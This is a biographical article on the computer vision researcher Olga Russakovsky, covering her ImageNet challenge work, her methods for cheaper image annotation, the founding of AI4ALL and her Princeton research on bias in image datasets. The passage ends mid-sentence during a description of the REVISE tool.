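# Olga Russakovsky: from a Stanford PhD with Fei-Fei Li to the Princeton faculty

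## Stanford, to 2015: mathematics, Fei-Fei Li's laboratory and the ImageNet challenge

Olga Russakovsky is a computer vision researcher and an associate professor of computer science at Princeton University, where she runs the Princeton Visual AI Lab. She co-founded AI4ALL, a US nonprofit that teaches AI to students from groups underrepresented in the field. Her most cited work is a 2015 paper on the ImageNet challenge, the yearly contest in which deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) first clearly outperformed older methods of recognising images.

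Computer vision is the branch of AI that builds systems to interpret images and video. Its simplest task is image classification, which means naming what an image shows without saying where it is. A photograph of a breakfast table might be labelled "toaster". Object detection means naming each object and drawing a box around it, so the same photograph would need boxes for the toaster, both mugs and the chair half hidden behind the table. Systems learn either task from annotation, the labels that people attach to images. A one-word label is cheap, but boxes around everything in a crowded room are slow and expensive to draw, and much of Russakovsky's early work concerns that cost. Researchers compare their systems on a benchmark, a fixed set of data with a scoring rule, whose organisers usually keep the answers to the test images secret.

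### From mathematics to computer vision

Russakovsky attended a mathematics camp at Stanford while in high school and later took her first degree there. Her curriculum vitae (Russakovsky, 2024) lists a bachelor's degree in mathematics in April 2007 and a master's in computer science two months later. Serafim Batzoglou, a computational biologist, supervised her master's thesis on ways of training a family of statistical models that label data. She stayed at Stanford for a doctorate and spent its first three years, 2007 to 2010, in the group of the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng. One paper from that time concerns a robot that operates lifts it has not seen before.

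Another study became the first part of her doctoral thesis. As Russakovsky (2015) explains in *Scaling Up Object Detection*, the usual detector then slid a window across the image and ran a classifier at every position and size. That meant about 50,000 regions for an image of 640 by 480 pixels, and half a million classifications for ten kinds of object. Her method first cut the image into small coherent patches, joined neighbouring patches into a limited number of likely boxes, and ran the classifier only on those. No single way of cutting suited every object. Fine patches kept a coffee mug separate from the table but broke a ski boot into fragments, and each extra round of cutting took time. She treated the choice of cuts as a Steiner tree problem, a known problem in graph theory in which the goal is to find the tree with the least total weight that connects a starting point to a required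 set of points. By solving it approximately, she found a small set of cuts that several kinds of object could share. Detection often ran ten times faster, at about the same accuracy.

In an interview for Downey's *Olga Russakovsky* (2023), a Princeton profile, Russakovsky remembered being one of three women in a graduate mathematics class of 30 to 40, and the only woman among the doctoral students in her first laboratory. "I sort of accepted it as the status quo," she said. Two years into the doctorate, she doubted herself so much that she could not move forward, though her work was going better than she felt it was. Fei-Fei Li, a computer vision researcher at Stanford, noticed that Russakovsky would take one timid step, panic, and take two steps back to rethink everything.

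Li became her adviser, and Russakovsky moved to Li's laboratory in 2010. She told Downey that Li warned her that women in the field did not get the same benefit of the doubt as men, and that they would have to keep this in mind even as professors. Their first joint paper, published that year, taught a system to recognize general properties such as "striped" or "shiny" instead of using a separate model for each object. This approach is attractive because N yes-or-no properties can in theory distinguish up to 2^N kinds of object. The paper used pictures from ImageNet.

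### Who built ImageNet, and who built the contest

ImageNet is a database of labelled images, arranged by the nouns of WordNet, an electronic dictionary that groups words by meaning and ranks them from general to specific. By August 2014 it held 14,197,122 images under 21,841 concepts. Russakovsky did not create it. The paper that introduced it dates from 2009, the year before she joined Fei-Fei Li. *Scalable Multi-label Annotation* (Deng, Russakovsky and colleagues, 2014) credits that paper to Jia Deng, Wei Dong, Richard Socher, Li-Jia Li, Kai Li and Fei-Fei Li. Downey writes that Russakovsky joined the team as a graduate student to launch ImageNet, but the dates and the author list do not support this. The award profile *Dr. Olga Russakovsky*, from AnitaB.org, an organisation for women in computing, is closer in calling her a lead author of the follow-up paper on the challenge.

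The ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, known as the ImageNet challenge, began in 2010 and used part of the ImageNet database. Russakovsky did a large share of the work on it, though she was one of several contributors. Researchers usually cite the first contest under Alexander Berg, later at the University of North Carolina. Hao Su was first author of the paper on the system for drawing boxes around objects. In her thesis, Russakovsky credits the challenge to "my colleagues and I" but says that she herself led the construction of the object detection benchmark, which became part of the contest in 2013.

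*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, the paper that describes the challenge as a whole, appeared as a preprint in 2014 and in a journal in 2015. Russakovsky and Deng are equal first authors and Li is the last author, with nine others between them. The paper had 48,232 citations by December 2024. Russakovsky, Deng, Berg, Li and Wei Liu shared the 2016 Everingham Prize, a computer vision award, for ImageNet and related datasets.

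### How the contest worked

The ImageNet challenge followed the model of PASCAL VOC, a European competition with 20 kinds of object and about 20,000 images. ImageNet's contest had 1,000 kinds of object, including about 120 breeds of dog. Teams received about 1.2 million labelled training images and 50,000 more for checking their progress, then submitted answers for 100,000 test images (150,000 in the first year). For contests after 2010, the organisers kept the test labels secret.

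The ImageNet challenge included classification from the start. In 2011 the organisers added single-object localization, in which a system had to name an object and draw a box around one example of it. A box counted as correct if the area it shared with the true box was more than half the total area the two covered. In 2013 they added detection, in which a system had to find every example of 200 kinds of object in each image.

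At this scale, each classification image carried only one label, so a picture labelled "strawberry" might also contain an apple, and a system that answered "apple" would unfairly lose the point. As a compromise, the organisers allowed five guesses per image and counted an error only if none matched the label. The share of test images with such an error is the "top-5 error", the figure for which the contest became known.

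The ImageNet team collected candidate pictures by querying several image search engines with each WordNet term, its synonyms and its translations into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, then read the term's definition and marked the pictures that matched. Several people judged each picture independently. A term like "Burmese cat" needed more votes per picture than "cat" because people agreed on it less readily. For each term, the team first collected at least ten votes on a sample of images and used them to estimate how reliable a given pattern of votes was. It then gathered votes on each remaining image until confidence passed a set threshold.

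One worker drew a single box, a second checked that it was tight, and a third checked that every example of the object had a box. Checking is much quicker than drawing, so this cost less than having several people draw the same box and comparing the results. In tests on ten kinds of object, 97.9% of images had every example boxed. For the one-word labels, Russakovsky and colleagues inspected 1,500 test images by hand and found five mistakes, an accuracy of 99.7%. These checks covered only whether the labels fitted the pictures. At Princeton, Russakovsky returned to the questions of whether the collection as a whole was balanced and whether its labels for people were acceptable.

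### The fall in error, and the comparison with people

| Year | Winning team | Top-5 error in classification |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC, with the University of Illinois and Rutgers | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | 25.8% |
| 2012 | SuperVision (University of Toronto) | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet (Google) | 6.7% |

The organisers changed some of the 1,000 categories before the 2011 and 2012 contests and then kept the data fixed, so the first two figures are only roughly comparable with the rest. The winners of 2010 and 2011 fed hand-designed measurements of the image into a separate classifier. SuperVision, a team of Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, won in 2012 by training one large neural network directly on the pixels. The runner-up was almost ten points behind at 26.2%. Most entrants had switched to such networks by 2013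 and nearly all by 2014.

Detection scores improved even faster. The standard measure, mean average precision, rewards a system for finding objects and penalises false alarms, and the best result rose from 22.6% in 2013 to 43.9% in 2014. But the organisers had enlarged the training set in between, and the 2014 winner had used additional data. To separate the causes, Russakovsky and colleagues compared the same system trained on the old data and on the new. The larger detection set and the extra pictures from the classification task each added between one and four percentage points. With the data held constant, one team's improvements in method added nearly six. The researchers concluded that better algorithms explained most of the rise, which is probably right, although the evidence comes from a handful of systems.

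Accuracy also varied widely between categories. When each category was scored by its best entry from any year, accuracy was 100% for 121 of the 1,000 categories and 59% for the hardest. Mammals were easy to classify, while hooks, water bottles and other shiny or transparent objects were hard.

The paper also reports how two people did on the same test. The first practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 test images at roughly one a minute, choosing up to five names for each from the list of 1,000, and missed 5.1%. GoogLeNet missed 6.8% of the same images, a gap that would arise by chance about one time in 45. The second person practised on only 100 images, labelled 258, and missed 12.0%, against 5.8% for GoogLeNet. Nearly half of that person's mistakes came from not realising that the right category was on the list.

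People and the network made mistakes on different pictures. More than a third of the first annotator's errors came from confusing closely related categories, such as breeds of dog, which the network distinguished well. The network had difficulty with small or thin objects, photographs with colour filters, and drawings or toys, which people recognised with almost no trouble.

According to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning error fell to 3.57% in 2015 and to 2.25% in 2017, when the organisers retired the classification contest. The book gives human error as about 5% and notes that people sometimes call a lower score "super-human". In the 2015 paper, the human figure is one well-practised person's result on 1,500 pictures, and a good part of the test measured memory for dog breeds.

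### The thesis: fewer questions for the annotators

Russakovsky submitted *Scaling Up Object Detection* in August 2015, the same summer she ran her first AI camp for high-school girls. The thesis covers the faster detector, the work on properties, a method that learns to locate objects from one-word labels alone, and the construction and analysis of the challenge. Its main subject is the effort of annotating images, which had become a pressing problem with the detection benchmark. People had to confirm only one object per image for classification, but for detection they had to say whether each of 200 kinds of object was present. Asking all 200 questions about each of the 60,000 validation and test images would have taken 80 times the effort of labelling the 150,000 classification images, not counting the work of drawing boxes.

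Deng and colleagues described the solution in *Scalable Multi-label Annotation*, on which Russakovsky was second author. The method relies on three regularities. The presence of different objects is correlated, so a picture without furniture has no chair or desk. People think in hierarchies and can spot "an animal" as fast as they can spot a rabbit. Most pictures contain no more than a dozen kinds of object, so the answer for nearly every kind is "no".

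Suppose an annotator must check 100 pictures for 20 kinds of animal, and 80 of the pictures show no animal. Asking about each animal in each picture takes 2,000 questions. Asking "is there an animal?" for every picture first takes 100 questions, and each "no" settles all 20 labels for that picture. Only the other 20 pictures need the full list, which adds 400 questions, for a total of 500. If 12 of the 20 animals are mammals and 10 of the remaining pictures show no mammal, first asking "is there a mammal?" for those 20 pictures adds 20 questions but removes 120, which reduces the total to 400.

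To choose a question, the algorithm calculates each one's utility, which is the average number of labels the answer will settle. In the invented case, "is there an animal?" has a utility of 20 × 80/100 = 16, while "is there a cat?" always has a utility of 1. The total answering time is the time one person needs to answer, multiplied by the number of people needed for a reliable enough majority vote. At each step the algorithm picks the question with the most utility per second. With real photographs, the best opening question was whether the image contained a mammal with claws or fingers, which settled 12 labels in 3 seconds. "Is there a living organism?" settled twice as many but took more than twice as long.

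On 20,000 images and 200 kinds of object, the method cut human time by a factor of about four under a strict demand for reliability and about six under a looser one. Its accuracy was slightly higher than that of asking about every kind of object in every image. These figures come from a simulation based on the speed and mistakes of real workers. Accuracy also overstates performance when almost every answer is "no". On a measure of the "yes" labels alone, both approaches scored around 60 out of 100 at the looser setting and around 76 at the strict one, so the labels still needed care.

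A weakness of this design is that a mistaken "no" near the top rules out every label beneath it. For the actual detection benchmark, the organisers therefore wrote the hierarchy of questions by hand and kept the questions broad and unambiguous. They preferred "is there a mammal?" to "is there an animal that can climb trees?", and they revised the wording over several rounds. Later researchers trained a model while the labelling was under way. *Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets* (2021) reports reaching 80% label accuracy on 100 ImageNet categories with 2.7 times fewer annotations than earlier work.

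### Guess or ask: "Best of both worlds"

*Best of both worlds* (2015), by Russakovsky, Li-Jia Li and Fei-Fei Li, combines an object detector with human annotators. It starts with a photograph of a cluttered room with 100 annotated objects. One of the best detectors of the time found six of them and raised about 500 false alarms. People could find the rest, but earlier studies had reported that drawing one accurate box around an object took 7 to 42 seconds. The paper's system decides at each step whether to rely on the detector or pay a person to answer a question, and which question to ask.

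The person who wants the image labelled sets up to two conditions, chosen from a minimum number of correct objects, a minimum precision (the share of returned boxes that are right) and a maximum amount of human time. The system then works in a loop:

1. Detectors and classifiers propose boxes and names, each with a probability of being correct. Adding up the probabilities gives the expected number of correct objects.
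2. The system considers the questions it could ask, of seven types. Some need only a yes or no, such as "is this box tight around a cat?". Others ask the worker to draw a new box or to name an object.
3. For each question it estimates how likely each answer is, given the picture, the earlier answers and the known error rate of workers on that type of question.
4. It works out how far each answer would improve the labelling, divides the expected gain by the seconds the question costs, and asks the best one. It looks two questions ahead, because naming an object yields no box until a second question follows.
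5. It updates the probabilities with the reply and repeats, until it meets the conditions or the time runs out. When the conditions include a precision, it returns the most probable boxes first and stops before the expected precision falls below the target.

In the paper's measurements, workers took about 5.9 seconds to judge a box, and they said "yes" to 77% of good boxes and "no" to 93% of bad ones. If the detector rates a box at 50% likely to be a cat, a "yes" raises the probability to 0.5 × 0.77 / (0.5 × 0.77 + 0.5 × 0.07), or about 92%, and a "no" lowers it to about 20%. Asking is less useful when the detector already rates the box at 98%. A "yes" raises that to nearly 100%, and a "no" still leaves it at 92%, because the worker is more likely to be wrong than the detector. If the requester wants 90% precision, neither answer changes what to do with that box, and the worker's time is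 better used elsewhere.

In tests on the 2014 detection data, again with simulated runs, the combination of people and detectors labelled clearly more objects than either alone when human time was short. Russakovsky reports in the thesis that choosing questions by calculation also worked better than choosing them at random, and that the system did better than the procedure used to annotate the challenge. A version limited to two kinds of yes-or-no question did worse. Reducing human errors noticeably increased the number of objects labelled. The largest source of those errors was judging whether a box was tight enough. Telling workers that the object should fill more than half the box did not help, because some objects, such as a corkscrew, fill very little of even a perfect box.

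## Carnegie Mellon and the founding of AI4ALL, 2015 to 2017

From September 2015 to June 2017 Russakovsky was a postdoctoral fellow at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, where she worked with the computer vision researchers Abhinav Gupta and Deva Ramanan. Her curriculum vitae shows a turn from still images to video in these years, with papers on detecting actions and on how people label them. It also shows that her invited talks, which had mostly carried the title of her thesis, "Scaling Up Object Detection", were called "The Human Side of Computer Vision" from February 2016.

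### One click instead of an outline

The first paper, *What's the Point* (Bearman, Russakovsky and colleagues, 2015), was on still images. It circulated in June 2015, before the move, and appeared at a conference in 2016. It is about semantic segmentation, the task of naming the kind of object at every pixel. Labeling training data for this task takes even longer than drawing boxes, because one accurate outline takes 54 to 79 seconds and a typical indoor scene contains 23 objects. The researchers instead asked annotators to click once on each kind of object.

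They used the 20 kinds of object in PASCAL VOC, the forerunner of the ImageNet challenge. An average image contains 1.5 of the 20 kinds and 2.8 individual objects. An annotator takes about a second to rule out each absent kind, or 18.5 seconds per image. The first click on each kind that is present takes 2.4 seconds, so labeling an image with clicks takes 18.5 + 1.5 × 2.4 = 22.1 seconds. A full outline takes 79 seconds per object, which brings the total to 18.5 + 2.8 × 79, or about 240 seconds. Listing which kinds are present takes 20 seconds, so the clicks add only about 2 seconds.

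Such lists show only that a cat is somewhere in the picture, so a network trained on them alone tends to label far too much of it "cat". Bearman and colleagues added a penalty of −log p for each clicked pixel, where p is the probability the network gives to the right name at that point. The penalty is about 0.1 when p = 0.9 and 2.3 when p = 0.1. Since a click doesn't show where an object ends, they also used an existing program that estimates how likely each pixel is to belong to any object, as opposed to grass or sky, and penalised the network when its predictions differed from those estimates.

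They scored the results by the same overlap ratio as the challenge's boxes, averaged over the kinds of object and the background. Lists alone gave 29.8%. Clicks raised this to 35.1%, the object estimates alone to 32.2%, and the two together to 42.7%. Full outlines still did much better, at 58.3%, if nobody counted the hours. Bearman and colleagues then fixed the budget at 60 hours of human time:

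| Type of annotation | Images labelled in 60 hours | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full outlines | 883 | 22.1% |
| List of objects present | 10,582 | 29.8% |
| One freehand squiggle per kind | 6,064 | 40.2% |
| One click per kind | 9,576 | 42.9% |

The table makes clicks look slightly better than they are, because the 29.8% score for lists is without the object estimates. Sixty hours is also little time to spend on a dataset that many laboratories will share. A mixture of full outlines for 100 images and clicks for the other 10,482 gave 53.1%, at an average of 24.5 seconds per image, which is probably the more useful result for someone planning a dataset. The network seems to need only a few outlines to learn how far objects extend, after which clicks are enough to show where they are.

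*PCAMs* (2020) credits Bearman and colleagues with introducing the same problem, and reports no other known publications on it in the years between. Ferrari took the idea further at Google. For *From colouring-in to pointillism* (2022), Benenson and Ferrari had annotators answer yes-or-no questions about single points, and released 22.6 million point labels covering 4,171 kinds of object and material.

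### How many questions to ask about a video

In *Much Ado About Time*, Sigurdsson, Russakovsky and colleagues (2016) tested how many questions to ask annotators after each viewing of a video. A person takes in a photograph in a fraction of a second, so asking one question at a time wastes little time. But a 30-second clip takes 15 seconds to watch even at double speed, so an annotator who answers only one question per viewing spends nearly all of their time watching.

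Their clips showed people doing household tasks, and the researchers wanted to mark which of 157 actions occurred in each. As in Russakovsky's earlier work with Deng, a hierarchy shortened the list. Annotators saw 52 questions, such as whether someone was handling a book, and only if they answered "yes" did they choose between opening, closing or holding it. The researchers recruited 674 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, paid them about $9.60 an hour, and compared versions of the task with between one and 52 questions per viewing.

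Asking all 52 questions at once took workers 1.1 minutes per video, compared with 8.6 minutes to cover the list at one question per viewing. In a test on 140 videos, recall (the share of actions present that workers ticked) fell from 56.3% with one question per viewing to 45.0% with all 52. Some loss was to be expected, since people can hold only about seven items in short-term memory. But precision rose from 81.0% to 86.4%. The researchers suspect precision was lower with single questions because workers who answer "no" again and again grow nervous and start ticking actions they are unsure of.

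The time saved allows for more workers. If each worker independently finds a share r of the actions, and an action counts once anyone has ticked it, k workers together find 1 − (1 − r)^k. At 45% each, two workers would find 70% and five would find 95%. In practice five passes found only 85.3%, probably because workers tend to overlook the same actions. That was still far more than the 66.7% found by asking one question at a time, which took slightly longer. Three passes found 76.7% in 3.8 minutes, compared with 7.1 minutes for the one-question version, with about the same precision.

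Attempts to make workers more careful mostly failed. Requiring a yes or no answer to every question lowered recall from 63.3% to 55.7% and took longer. Asking for a short written summary of the clip added 36 seconds without a clear gain. The long list's advantage grew with video length and almost disappeared for clips under 20 seconds, so the finding does not show that the older practice is wrong for photographs.

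With this method, the team raised the number of labels on 1,815 test videos from 3.7 to 9.0 per video. The clips came from scripts that other workers had written and acted out, and Sigurdsson and colleagues measured recall against the clips' original labels. It is therefore unknown how often annotators missed unscripted actions.

### The Stanford camp

Early in 2015, according to an older history by AI4ALL, Russakovsky went to Fei-Fei Li with an idea for bringing underrepresented people into AI. She told Downey that the mathematics camp she attended in her school years had shown her how much such an early experience can shape a life. She also recalled teaching at a summer camp where boys told one of the four girls in a class of 30 that girls were not good at mathematics.

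Russakovsky and Li founded the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's Outreach Summer, or SAILORS, with Rick Sommer, who directed Stanford's programmes for school pupils. The first camp, which was free, ran from 3 to 14 August 2015 for girls about to enter tenth grade (aged about 15). Its flyer (Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, 2015) carried the slogan "AI will change the world. Who will change AI?", which AI4ALL later adopted.

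More than 40 professors and graduate students volunteered. Each morning a professor lectured, and a graduate student then taught one technique from the lecture. For two hours a day the girls worked in groups of six on a research project with a social purpose. One group filmed people at a hand-sanitiser dispenser and labelled each frame according to whether anyone was using it. They first tuned a simple detector by hand, then trained a classifier on their labels and found that it did much better. Other groups sorted messages sent during Hurricane Sandy to find requests for food, distinguished tumours from healthy tissue by their gene activity, or programmed small robot cars. The girls also had sessions on teamwork and on how to respond to slights.

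Li told The Stanford Daily (2016) that the camp rested on a hypothesis: "a humanistic mission statement would attract more diverse students." The organisers studied the first year's results themselves. Vachovsky, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Towards More Gender Diversity in CS through an Artificial Intelligence Summer Program*, with Russakovsky, Sommer and Li among the authors, surveyed all 24 girls before and after the two weeks. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average answer rose on eight of ten measures by more than chance would easily explain:

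| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to have a career in AI | 3.50 | 4.08 |
| Knows girls she is comfortable asking for help with computer science | 3.08 | 3.92 |
| Likely to study AI | 3.79 | 4.25 |
| Can succeed in AI | 4.17 | 4.50 |
| Wants to learn more about AI or do research in it | 4.71 | 4.75 |
| Wants to do research in computer science | 4.50 | 4.50 |

The measures in the last two rows did not clearly change, and they had little room to rise. More girls also named a role model in AI, and scores improved on three of five technical questions.

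The study had no comparison group, although the nearly 190 girls who applied without getting a place could have served as one. Without one, it is impossible to tell how much of the change came from this camp and how much would have followed any enjoyable fortnight with attentive adults. The survey also doesn't test Li's hypothesis, since every girl got the same socially minded curriculum. Vachovsky and colleagues acknowledge that the answers were not anonymous and that staff had discussed some of the camp's goals with the girls, which may have influenced what they wrote. Because the survey was taken on the last day, it records only intentions, and it would take years of follow-up to establish whether the girls went on to study computer science.

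The larger difficulty is selection. All 24 girls had high grades and some programming experience, so the first camp mostly encouraged girls who were already heading towards the field. According to *Making Smart Machines Fair* (McIntosh, 2018), Russakovsky's original idea was to reach poorer and minority girls in particular, but the organisers reported that the camp reached no low-income, African American or Latino students.

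### A national organisation

Rab Govil, an entrepreneur whose daughter attended the camp in 2016, helped the three founders plan a national nonprofit, AI4ALL. In 2017 AI4ALL received money from Melinda Gates's company Pivotal Ventures and from Jensen and Lori Huang, hired Tess Posner as its first chief executive, and opened a second camp at the University of California, Berkeley. Sources give different dates for its founding. Russakovsky's curriculum vitae and MIT Technology Review date her role from 2016, while her Princeton homepage and AI4ALL's *Our Story* give 2017 as the founding year. The earlier date probably refers to the planning and the later one to the formal start. Russakovsky joined the founding board and is now the board's chair.

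Four more universities opened camps in 2018: Boston, Carnegie Mellon, Simon Fraser and Princeton, where Russakovsky had joined the faculty. She directed the Princeton camp with Edward Felten, a computer scientist working on technology policy. The camp takes pupils about to enter eleventh grade, encourages applications from Black, Latino and Native American students, and teaches policy alongside the technology, with a trip to Washington. According to *Bringing a broader vision to artificial intelligence* (Nathans, 2018), the first group was mostly female and mostly non-white, and many expected to be the first in their families to attend college. This group was much closer to the original aim than the Stanford group of 2015.

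The six camps held in 2018 taught 150 students in total. That year, the journalist Lauren Smiley wrote in The Atlantic that such programmes were worthwhile but far too small, because the technology industry was short of tens of thousands of women and minorities. She thought basic coding lessons in all schools would reach more people. AI4ALL released a free curriculum for teachers in 2019, and its summer camps grew to 16 sites. In late 2022 it suspended its high-school programmes to concentrate on helping college students find internships and research posts. The Princeton camp continued after that decision, and Russakovsky's curriculum vitae still listed her as its co-director in December 2024.

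### Honours for the data and for the camp

Foreign Policy magazine named Russakovsky and Li among its 100 Leading Global Thinkers of 2015 for founding the Stanford camp, which had run once by then. She shared the 2016 Everingham Prize with four ImageNet colleagues for "a series of datasets and challenges since 2010". The prize is named after Mark Everingham, a leading figure in PASCAL VOC.

In 2017 MIT Technology Review put her on its list of 35 Innovators Under 35, as an inventor. According to AI4ALL, the magazine honoured her method for labelling images efficiently at large scale and her work to change who enters the field. AI4ALL's claim in its announcement that the method was crucial to the creation of ImageNet is overstated, because the method came five years after the database.

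### The case for a more varied field

Russakovsky explained her reasons for this work in *AI's Research Rut*, an opinion article for MIT Technology Review in August 2016. She argued that people picture AI as one thing, such as a humanoid robot, a self-driving car or deep learning. Students who like that one thing enter the field, find role models who are all alike, and stay only if they fit in. As a result, she argued, the field keeps producing people who "read the same books as kids" and do the same kinds of research, and it loses those who would have seen other uses for AI. She suggested that a team working on hunger would benefit from someone who knows poor countries first-hand, and a team building assistive devices from researchers with disabilities.

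The article presents these points as questions and cites no studies. It also conflates two kinds of diversity. Her example of a medical team that needs people trained in biology supports mixing disciplines, which a group of men from similar social backgrounds could do. The case for recruiting more women and minorities depends on a further premise, that people's experiences affect which problems they notice and think worth solving. That premise is plausible, and the hunger example relies on it, but it is the part of the argument that most needs evidence.

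When asked in 2023 why the field was still so uniform, Russakovsky cited unequal access, a shortage of role models and implicit bias in hiring, according to Princeton CITP. A summer camp can help with the first two but not with bias in hiring.

"Forget political correctness," Russakovsky told McIntosh in 2018, "diversity brings better outcomes." But McIntosh also reports, in a paraphrase, that Russakovsky and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan recognised that a more diverse workforce would not be enough to remove bias from AI. The same article describes how Google's photo software labelled a picture of a Black couple "gorillas" in 2015. Some experts thought a more inclusive team would probably have made sure that the system learned from a full range of faces. McIntosh also describes a finding by Narayanan and two colleagues that programs trained on ordinary text pick up stereotypes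 about race and gender from the language itself. Any team that trains on the same text will get the same stereotypes, whoever its members are, unless it measures and corrects for them. In February 2018 Narayanan and Russakovsky won a university grant to start doing that for images.

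## Princeton, 2017 to 2022: a new laboratory and research on bias in image data

Russakovsky joined Princeton as an assistant professor of computer science in the autumn of 2017 and set up the Princeton Visual AI Lab. Alongside its work on bias, the lab continued her research on video and took up image captioning and navigation. Princeton University's *Empowering young AI researchers, and advancing robots’ powers of perception* describes one of the lab's models, which steered a simulated robot from room to room using written instructions and followed them correctly more than half the time.

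Russakovsky's talks reflect her shift toward fairness and bias. In early 2018 she was still speaking on "The Human Side of Computer Vision", but every invited research talk she lists from June 2018 to the end of 2020 has "fairness" or "bias" in its title. In September 2018 she began a project on fairness in ImageNet, funded by the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency for basic research.

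Part of the reason was that image systems were failing some people far more often than others. Gender Shades, a well-known 2018 study, tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from their face. Downey reports that the programs misclassified 21 to 35% of darker-skinned women and fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men. Russakovsky attributed the gap to training data with many more pictures of white men than of Black women. This is an example of dataset bias, a skew in a dataset's contents or labels that a system trained on it can learn.

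Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, give a simple example. Suppose a system must learn to tell whether a person is painting, and its training set has 80 pictures:

| | Painting | Not painting |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 30 | 10 |
| Men | 10 | 30 |

In a new picture, a table might hide the person's hands, so the model cannot tell whether they are holding a brush. It has learned that three quarters of the women in its training pictures were painting and three quarters of the men were not, so its best guess is "painting" for every woman whose hands are hidden and "not painting" for every such man. This makes the model's answers more skewed than the pictures it learned from.

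Researchers can try to correct bias during training, but most methods for doing so need labels for gender or race, and they often lower accuracy. Russakovsky and her colleagues concluded that the datasets themselves needed to be fixed, and started with ImageNet.

### Sorting ImageNet's categories of people

ImageNet took 2,832 categories for people from WordNet. The ImageNet challenge used only three of these: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. When the team built the database, it dropped terms that WordNet's definitions marked as offensive, but many slurs were not marked and stayed in.

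Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairer Datasets*, applied two filters. In the first, 12 graduate students in the Princeton department read the name and definition of each category and marked it as offensive, sensitive or safe. Slurs and profanity counted as offensive. Sensitive terms, such as those for religion or sexual orientation, could hurt someone if a system applied them wrongly. The students' instructions were to mark a term as unsafe if in doubt.

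The second filter removed inoffensive categories that a photograph cannot show, such as "philanthropist." Search engines still return pictures for such terms, usually the most distinctive ones. For "Bahamian" they returned mostly people in traditional costume, which Bahamians wear only on special occasions, and a model trained on those pictures would learn to associate Bahamians with the costume. The researchers therefore asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to rate, from 1 to 5, how easily each remaining term called up a mental image. They mixed in 20 terms with obvious answers and discarded the ratings of workers who did badly on them. They kept categories that averaged at least 4, such as "rock star" (4.86), and removed those that scored lower, such as "bookworm" (3.77) and "hobbyist" (1.20).

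| Stage | Categories of people | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |
| After removing unsafe terms | 1,239 | 577,244 |
| After removing terms that are hard to picture | 158 | 133,697 |

The second test is weaker, because a word can be easy to picture even when a photograph can't show whether it applies to someone. "Sister" scored 4.6, although a sister looks like any other girl or woman. Workers also gave low scores to words they did not know. "Cotter", a kind of Scottish peasant, got 1.70, against 3.36 for "peasant". Twelve students from one department are also a narrow panel for judging offence, even though they came from four countries. The team planned to let the public report further terms.

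In March 2021, ImageNet (2021) announced that it had removed 2,702 categories of people from the full database, but the paper's figures imply 2,674. The 1,000 categories used in the challenge did not change.

Yang and colleagues also examined who appeared in the categories that passed. They sampled 100 images from each of 139 of these categories that had at least that many, and had workers record the apparent gender, skin colour and age of the people shown. On average, only 6.2% of a category's images showed someone with dark skin, but the share was 66.4% for "rapper" and 34.5% for "basketball player".

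The researchers decided not to publish these labels, since a wrong guess about someone's gender or age could distress the person in the photograph. They proposed a web tool that would balance a category on request by leaving out pictures of the overrepresented group. They estimated that it could balance gender in 131 categories and skin colour in 117. Because the labels are withheld, outsiders cannot use them to check whether a model makes more mistakes on one group than on another.

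### Crawford and Paglen's objection

The team described this work publicly on 17 September 2019. Two days later Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, and the artist Trevor Paglen published *Excavating AI*, the best-known attack on ImageNet's images of people. They had trained a system on the people categories alone and put it online as ImageNet Roulette, which labelled any face a user uploaded. In the database itself they found a woman on a beach towel labelled "kleptomaniac" and a sleeping airline passenger labelled "snob".

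Yang and colleagues started the project a year before the app went viral, disabled downloads of the full database in January 2019 and submitted the paper for review in August. These dates do not support Smithsonian Magazine's account, which presented the removal of 600,000 images as a reversal that came shortly after the app's spread. The app may have influenced when the researchers announced the plan, but it did not prompt the work. Crawford and Paglen thank Russakovsky and Narayanan in their acknowledgements.

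Crawford and Paglen object mainly to labelling people by sight, even with inoffensive words, because it assumes that character or status shows in the face, as the old pseudoscience of physiognomy did. They conclude that there is no easy technical fix, such as deleting terms or evening out skin tones. Yang and colleagues conceded much of this with their second filter, which rejected 1,081 inoffensive categories because they were too hard to picture. The two groups disagree about the remaining categories, since Crawford and Paglen regard any scheme for sorting people as political, whereas Yang and colleagues thought some labels defensible in some uses, such as recognising swimmers for safety monitoring. That seems reasonable for "swimmer" but is harder to defend for "bridegroom", and Yang and colleagues themselves asked whether that category was full of cultural assumptions.

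Crawford and Paglen also argued that deletion would not recall the many copies researchers had already downloaded, and would make it harder to trace where a working system's prejudices came from. They told The Art Newspaper (2019) that they welcomed the removal as a first step. Paglen said in WIRED (2019) that the people who built such datasets seemed "to have had no idea what's in them". That is close to the truth for ImageNet's people categories, since ImageNet's own team later judged 1,593 of the 2,832 unsafe.

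### REVISE: searching a dataset for skews

Checking ImageNet by hand took more than a year. *REVISE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020), short for "REvealing VIsual biaSEs", automated part of this kind of inspection for any image dataset. Angelina Wang, then Russakovsky's doctoral student, wrote the first version with Narayanan and Russakovsky, and six more authors joined for a longer journal version in 2022.

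The tool analyses the images and any annotations, and calculates statistics on objects, people and geography. It counts how often each kind of object appears, at what size, in what surroundings and alongside which other objects. It compares groups of people by how large they appear in the picture, how close they are to the centre, and which objects and scenes surround them. It also compares countries and regions. It then suggests remedies, often a search query to find the missing kind of picture. In COCO, a widely used detection dataset, 77% of aeroplanes fill more than 9.3% of the image because few pictures show them in flight, so the tool suggests searching for aeroplanes together with mountains or desert.

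One finding shows why counting alone is not enough. In Google's OpenImages dataset, men and women appear with organs (the musical instrument) about equally often, so a count shows no bias. REVISE also estimates how far a person is from an object:

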